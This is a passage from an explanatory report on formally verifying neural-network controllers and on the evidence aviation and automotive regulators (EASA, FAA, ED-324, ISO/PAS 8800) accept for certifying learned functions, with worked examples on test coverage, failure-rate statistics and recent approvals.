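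This is the most complete route so far from a trained network to code with an unlimited safety guarantee. Generating the code took another one and a half to two hours per network, which is acceptable for work that developers do once. But the two collision-avoidance networks belong to a larger set that is unsafe as a whole, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the complete system.

The numbers are also surprisingly wide. The first cruise controller needs almost 32 bits even though it can tolerate an error of 1.0 in its acceleration. The 16-bit versions of the helicopter models stayed far closer to the originals in tests on sample inputs. Daisy must cover the worst case for every input, and its bounds probably add up many errors that rarely occur together.

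### Checking the driving code itself

CoCoSaFe applies invariants directly to a controller's source code. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, use it on two functions of a car, cruise control and lane keeping. The functions affect each other, because a car that goes too fast can't follow a tight curve. Contracts allow engineers to verify them separately. Each contract states what one function guarantees and what it assumes about the other. Cruise control, for example, has to keep the speed v low enough for the curve:

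v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and κ is the curvature. With μ = 0.8 and the tightest curve in the study, the limit is 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. Lane keeping can then assume a speed within the agreed range.

For each function, an algorithm computes a safe set of states. From any state in the set, some action will keep the car in the set, whatever the car in front does within given limits. A software verifier, CBMC, then checks that running the controller's C++ code for one cycle from any state in the set keeps the car in the set. One cycle is enough, for the same reason as with the robot. The check also finds ordinary programming errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

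CBMC could not finish within an hour when checking a neural cruise controller with only 151 parameters, so Nenchev and colleagues divided the work into three parts. CBMC ran the complete controller on two chosen states, then checked the supporting code with a three-unit network in place of the real one. The network verifier Marabou then checked the real network against the safe set. Together, these steps took 21 minutes and showed that the neural controller was unsafe because it didn't slow the car enough when the car in front braked.

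Five of the seven controllers in the study failed as first tuned. One of them, a lane-keeping formula, passed after the team changed one parameter. The two that passed immediately use model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead. Their developers had computed the plans in advance and stored them as 348 and 144 simple control laws, each for a different region of states. The successes therefore support rule-based controllers more than networks, and CoCoSaFe has yet to prove a neural controller safe.

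If a network did pass, the proof would have a gap, because CBMC checks the supporting code together with the real network only on the two chosen states. All three steps could miss an error that depends on the real network's size or weights. Marabou's result may also not cover rounding in the deployed code.

### What the proofs still assume

Each of these proofs depends on equations for the machine and limits on its surroundings. Every collision-avoidance system needs such limits, because a faster intruder determined to hit the aircraft can do so whatever the controller does. But the limits may be narrow. CoCoSaFe's safe sets assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², while the controlled car can brake at 4 m/s². The proof doesn't cover the car in front making an emergency stop on a dry road, which can easily exceed 2 m/s².

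Whether a network passes verification can also depend on how the model treats time. In the competition's pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Delay also matters, because an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second covers 500 feet in half a second, the whole radius of the danger zone in Bak and Tran's study. Proofs in differential dynamic logic typically assume that the controller runs at least once every T seconds. A WCET bound for the network's code can justify part of that assumption, so static code is directly useful to the closed-loop proof.

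Sensor errors are easy to include if they have a known limit. In the game between Demon and Angel, Angel can distort the readings as well as the commands, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved a version of the robot safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both. But their larger case studies cover only errors in the controller's output, and Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception.

Cameras make a closed-loop proof much harder, because the proof requires a description of the inputs the network can receive in each state. For a cruise controller, these are the distance and the speeds, but with a camera they are all the images that a given street could produce, which nobody can describe mathematically. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements refer to objects and their positions, not to pixels. They propose separating perception from control, with a contract that states how far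 the reported positions may be from the true ones and under what conditions.

Engineers could then prove the controller safe for any error the contract allows. But the evidence that a perception network meets its contract is statistical. If an error bound holds for 99.9% of images and the system processes ten images a second, the bound will fail about 36 times an hour on average. Many of those failures may be harmless, but a proof of safety for unlimited time assumes that the bound never fails.

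## What evidence regulators accept for a learned controller

A regulator has to accept the evidence for a learned controller before an aircraft can carry passengers with it on board. For conventional software, engineers link each piece of code to a requirement and measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. With a neural network, they can't link individual weights to requirements, because no requirement determines an individual weight, and the test measurement is nearly meaningless.

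### What test coverage measures

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code the tests reached. Unreached code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. The standard uses three measures of this structural coverage:

- Statement coverage, for levels A to C, means that the tests execute every statement.
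- Decision coverage, for levels A and B, means that every decision, such as the condition of an "if" statement, comes out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A, also requires tests which show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program raises an alert if an intruder is close and either fast or turning. One test that raises the alert is enough for statement coverage. Decision coverage also requires a test that doesn't raise it, and MC/DC requires four tests in total.

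| Test | Close | Fast | Turning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the intruder is close, so they show that closeness affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for speed, and tests 3 and 4 do the same for turning. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024 tests, while MC/DC can take as few as 11.

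A network's code contains hardly any decisions. Each layer of an ACAS Xu network runs one short loop, whose only condition is ReLU's comparison with zero. A single input executes every statement and almost certainly makes some of the 50 units in each layer positive and others negative, which covers both outcomes of the comparison. MC/DC requires nothing more when a decision has only one condition. The same input would still give full coverage if all the weights were random. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also point out, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

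A stricter measure could count each of the 300 units as a separate decision. A fairly small set of inputs might switch every unit both on and off, but the network's behaviour depends on how the units combine, and there are far too many combinations to test.

For rule sets, coverage depends on how developers store the rules. The dtControl tree for an aircraft controller has 913,857 nodes, of which about 457,000 are final actions. If the tree is C code, statement coverage requires about 457,000 tests, which a program can generate. If the tree is in a data file, a handful of tests cover the interpreter but provide no evidence about the rules.

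### Data and operating conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to make up for the missing evidence with what it calls learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the training process and to show that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe objectives for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the training, validation and test data. Developers also have to record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data to final weights. If a network malfunctions, engineers can then look for a gap or a wrong label in the data, much as they would trace a software bug to a bad requirement.

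Good data doesn't guarantee a good network. The first ACAS Xu network learned from the table's own scores, which were about as complete and accurate as training data can be, but it still didn't always reproduce the table's advice.

Developers also have to describe the conditions in which the network should work (its operational design domain) and show that their data covers them. For ACAS Xu, the domain is a range for each distance, angle and speed. Dividing five such quantities into ten steps each gives 100,000 cells, and developers can easily put samples in all of them. The helicopter weight estimator takes 20 quantities at each of 16 points in time, and dividing them the same way gives 10^20 cells for a single point. Someone has to decide which of those combinations occur in flight, since many never do.

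Tests that cover every cell still leave points within each cell untested. A jump in advice at 180 degrees led to one of Bak and Tran's simulated collisions. The jump lay within the domain, and samples on either side of it might have looked reasonable.

### How many trials without a failure

Another substitute is to test the network on many random situations and infer how often it fails. If the probability of failure in one trial is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to make this probability at most 0.05:

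n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of one in a million, n is 2,995,731 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the required total rises to about 4.7 million.

The same formula gives the amount of flying needed to establish safety from flight experience alone. The table assumes the customary limits for large aircraft and a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

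| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous (level B) | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Regulators don't ask for these figures for conventional software. The limits apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C relies on requirements, reviews and tests to keep errors out of the code. But a developer who can't supply that evidence and offers test results instead has to meet these figures, which is feasible at level C but not at level A.

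Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million simulated encounters, more than three times the number needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million. The result depends on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones. A low average failure rate can also hide a situation in which the controller always fails, such as those Bak and Tran found with a backward search.

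What counts as a trial also matters. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second and fails once per million still fails about every five and a half hours, and successive decisions in a flight aren't independent trials. If developers retrain the network after a failure, they need new trials, because they used the old ones to improve it.

### Bounds on generalization and robustness

Few networks are free of errors, so EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs. With a separate test set of n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

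true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n).

About 15,000 samples reduce the extra term to one percentage point. This is useful for a function that may sometimes be wrong, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

Bounds that rely on the training data are much weaker, because training fits the weights to those samples. The simplest such bound replaces ln 20 with ln(20N), where N is the number of networks that training could have produced. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters of 32 bits each, so N can be as large as 2^425,760. A margin of one percentage point then requires about 1.5 billion samples, more than ten times the number of situations in the table. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but a developer with enough data is usually better off keeping some of it for testing.

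Robustness evidence, from tests or a network verifier, does not show that a network's advice is correct, because the network can give the same bad advice for every nearby input. Robustness also cannot be required for every input. A controller that gives more than one action has to switch between them somewhere, and almost identical situations on either side of that boundary will get different actions.

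EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* acknowledges that EASA's guidance needed further research in several areas before developers would have practicable ways to meet it. The MLEAP project studied methods for generalization, data completeness and robustness, the areas where the substitutes are weakest.

### ED-324 and the W-shaped process

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is trying to turn these ideas into an agreed process. Its draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the code that prepares their inputs and outputs.

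Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. ED-324 has two phases, training and implementation, each with its own V, and the two Vs form a W. The requirements for the constituent come from the aircraft's normal system and safety processes. The first V includes collecting and checking the data as well as training. In the second, engineers work from the model description and follow DO-178C, or the equivalent standard for hardware, then test the network as part of the whole system.

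DO-178C is unchanged, so static memory, WCET analysis and certified compilation are as useful as usual in the second V. The first V provides new evidence that replaces the step-by-step refinement from requirements to code.

A conventional program has a bug if it breaks a requirement for even one input. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation on the seventh draft, instead treats a model's safety as a matter of reaching performance thresholds and accepting some error. A network that is wrong 1% of the time can therefore meet its requirements if the rest of the system can tolerate those errors.

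The committee has limited the first issue of the standard to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and to models whose training ends before deployment. Developers can't use the standard for functions that the safety assessment puts above level C, such as fly-by-wire controls. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

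A runtime monitor might help a developer stay within the limit. If engineers can show that a proved monitor catches every dangerous command, safety assessors may rate the network's own failures as less severe. But Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA won't lower the level of a network just because it is part of a larger system.

Publication of the standard has been delayed. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

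The restriction to supervised learning is awkward for controllers because the natural way to train one is reinforcement learning, where software tries actions and learns from rewards. Often nobody knows the best action in a given situation, but the outcome is easy to score. EUROCAE plans a report on how reinforcement learning fits with ED-324, with a target date of 30 June 2027, and the committee intends to cover the method in a second issue.

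ACAS Xu suggests a way around this. Its developers computed the scores with dynamic programming and then trained a network to copy them, which is supervised learning. A developer could likewise train a second network to copy the actions of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. But the developer would then have to show that those actions were right, and checking how well the second network copies them, as part of the W-shaped process, can't show that.

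### EASA's move from guidance to rules

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers, which are not binding in themselves. It can make them binding for a particular aircraft through a special condition, an extra requirement for features that the existing rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

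Those objectives cover implementation as well as training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must document every conversion the trained model goes through before it runs on the aircraft, and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. If developers later change the processor or the development tools, they must work out which evidence to produce again. They need to qualify the training software only if they rely on it as evidence, and EASA prefers them to rely on checks of the finished network.

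EASA also grades systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the AI assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it can act under a person's supervision, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice at the wrong moment could still contribute to a serious accident.

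EASA is developing general rules for AI in aviation. Its proposal of 10 November 2025, NPA 2025-07, responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

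EASA (2026) released its latest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, in June for comment by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, so it covers several kinds of controller that ED-324 leaves out.

It is not clear whether EASA would count a large rule set as symbolic AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA uses the term for systems in which a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge. EASA distinguishes these from traditional programs, whose rules people wrote into the code and can trace. A table or decision tree would probably count as traditional software, because it draws no conclusions of its own in flight. But by this account the ACAS Xu table doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody wrote its entries by hand or can trace them to requirements.

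The blog post also describes a proposal that would let EASA lower the required assurance by one level if developers can demonstrate that a system makes flying safer overall, though never for catastrophic failure conditions. This could help a collision-avoidance system that prevents many collisions, even if it causes a few new ones of the kind Bak and Tran found.

### The FAA's preference for individual projects

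The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap starts with frozen models in less critical functions. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on what evidence is needed.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process over the finished network. It wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the model, and then show that the deployed system meets them:

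- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
- how much the outputs change when the inputs change slightly
- whether the data covers all valid inputs

The FAA's position is reasonable, because two teams can follow the same process and produce networks of very different quality. But measurements of the finished network are subject to the limits on statistical evidence, especially for rare failures. EASA also wants performance and robustness results, so the two regulators differ more in emphasis than in the evidence they would look at. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may still have to prepare the evidence twice.

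The FAA's research suggests a larger role for monitors. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance among other ways to reduce risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and better methods of handling uncertainty in the models.

### Road vehicles

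In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends two existing automotive standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults and, like DO-178C, recommends MC/DC for the most critical software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument from developers that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence about the data, the model and its use on the road. Unlike ED-324, it doesn't confine networks to less critical functions, so more depends on the quality of each developer's argument.

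### What regulators have approved

At least one learned function has passed certification. In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced its approval of an Embraer system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of the runway, along with a special condition for AI in aircraft. The system contains frozen multi-layer perceptrons, which are ordinary feed-forward networks. Embraer chose them because they are fast and need little memory and processing.

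Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that EASA has since approved Embraer's runway system for the E-Jet E2 airliners. During the approach, the system repeatedly calculates whether the remaining distance is enough, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability, and the state of the runway. The article doesn't mention neural networks, but it describes a system with the same name and purpose, first certified in Brazil.

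The main safeguard is that the system, which ANAC classes as Level 1, can only give warnings. If it fails to warn, the crew still have their usual landing calculations. A false warning may lead them to abandon a landing that would have been safe. Neither ANAC nor the article gives a software level.

The FAA has gone less far. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins had to describe the network and its operating conditions, the data and training, and the test results. The agreement is recorded in an approved issue paper, which does not authorize installation of the product. The function is level D, where DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage. The two gaps that make networks difficult to certify at higher levels therefore hardly arise, so the case is of limited use to developers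 of more critical systems.

The Collins network replaces an algorithm that takes much more computation, just as the ACAS Xu networks replace a table. Developers of such networks can check them against a trusted calculation and use it to generate as many correct examples as they want. A network that interprets camera images has no such reference, so its approval would be a stronger precedent.

Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA expected to approve a system that detects other aircraft soon after approving the first runway system. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites the head of EASA's AI programme as saying that certification was possible in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service. It is unclear whether EASA has given that approval. Neither the Embraer system nor the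 Collins network gives a learned function any authority over an aircraft's controls.
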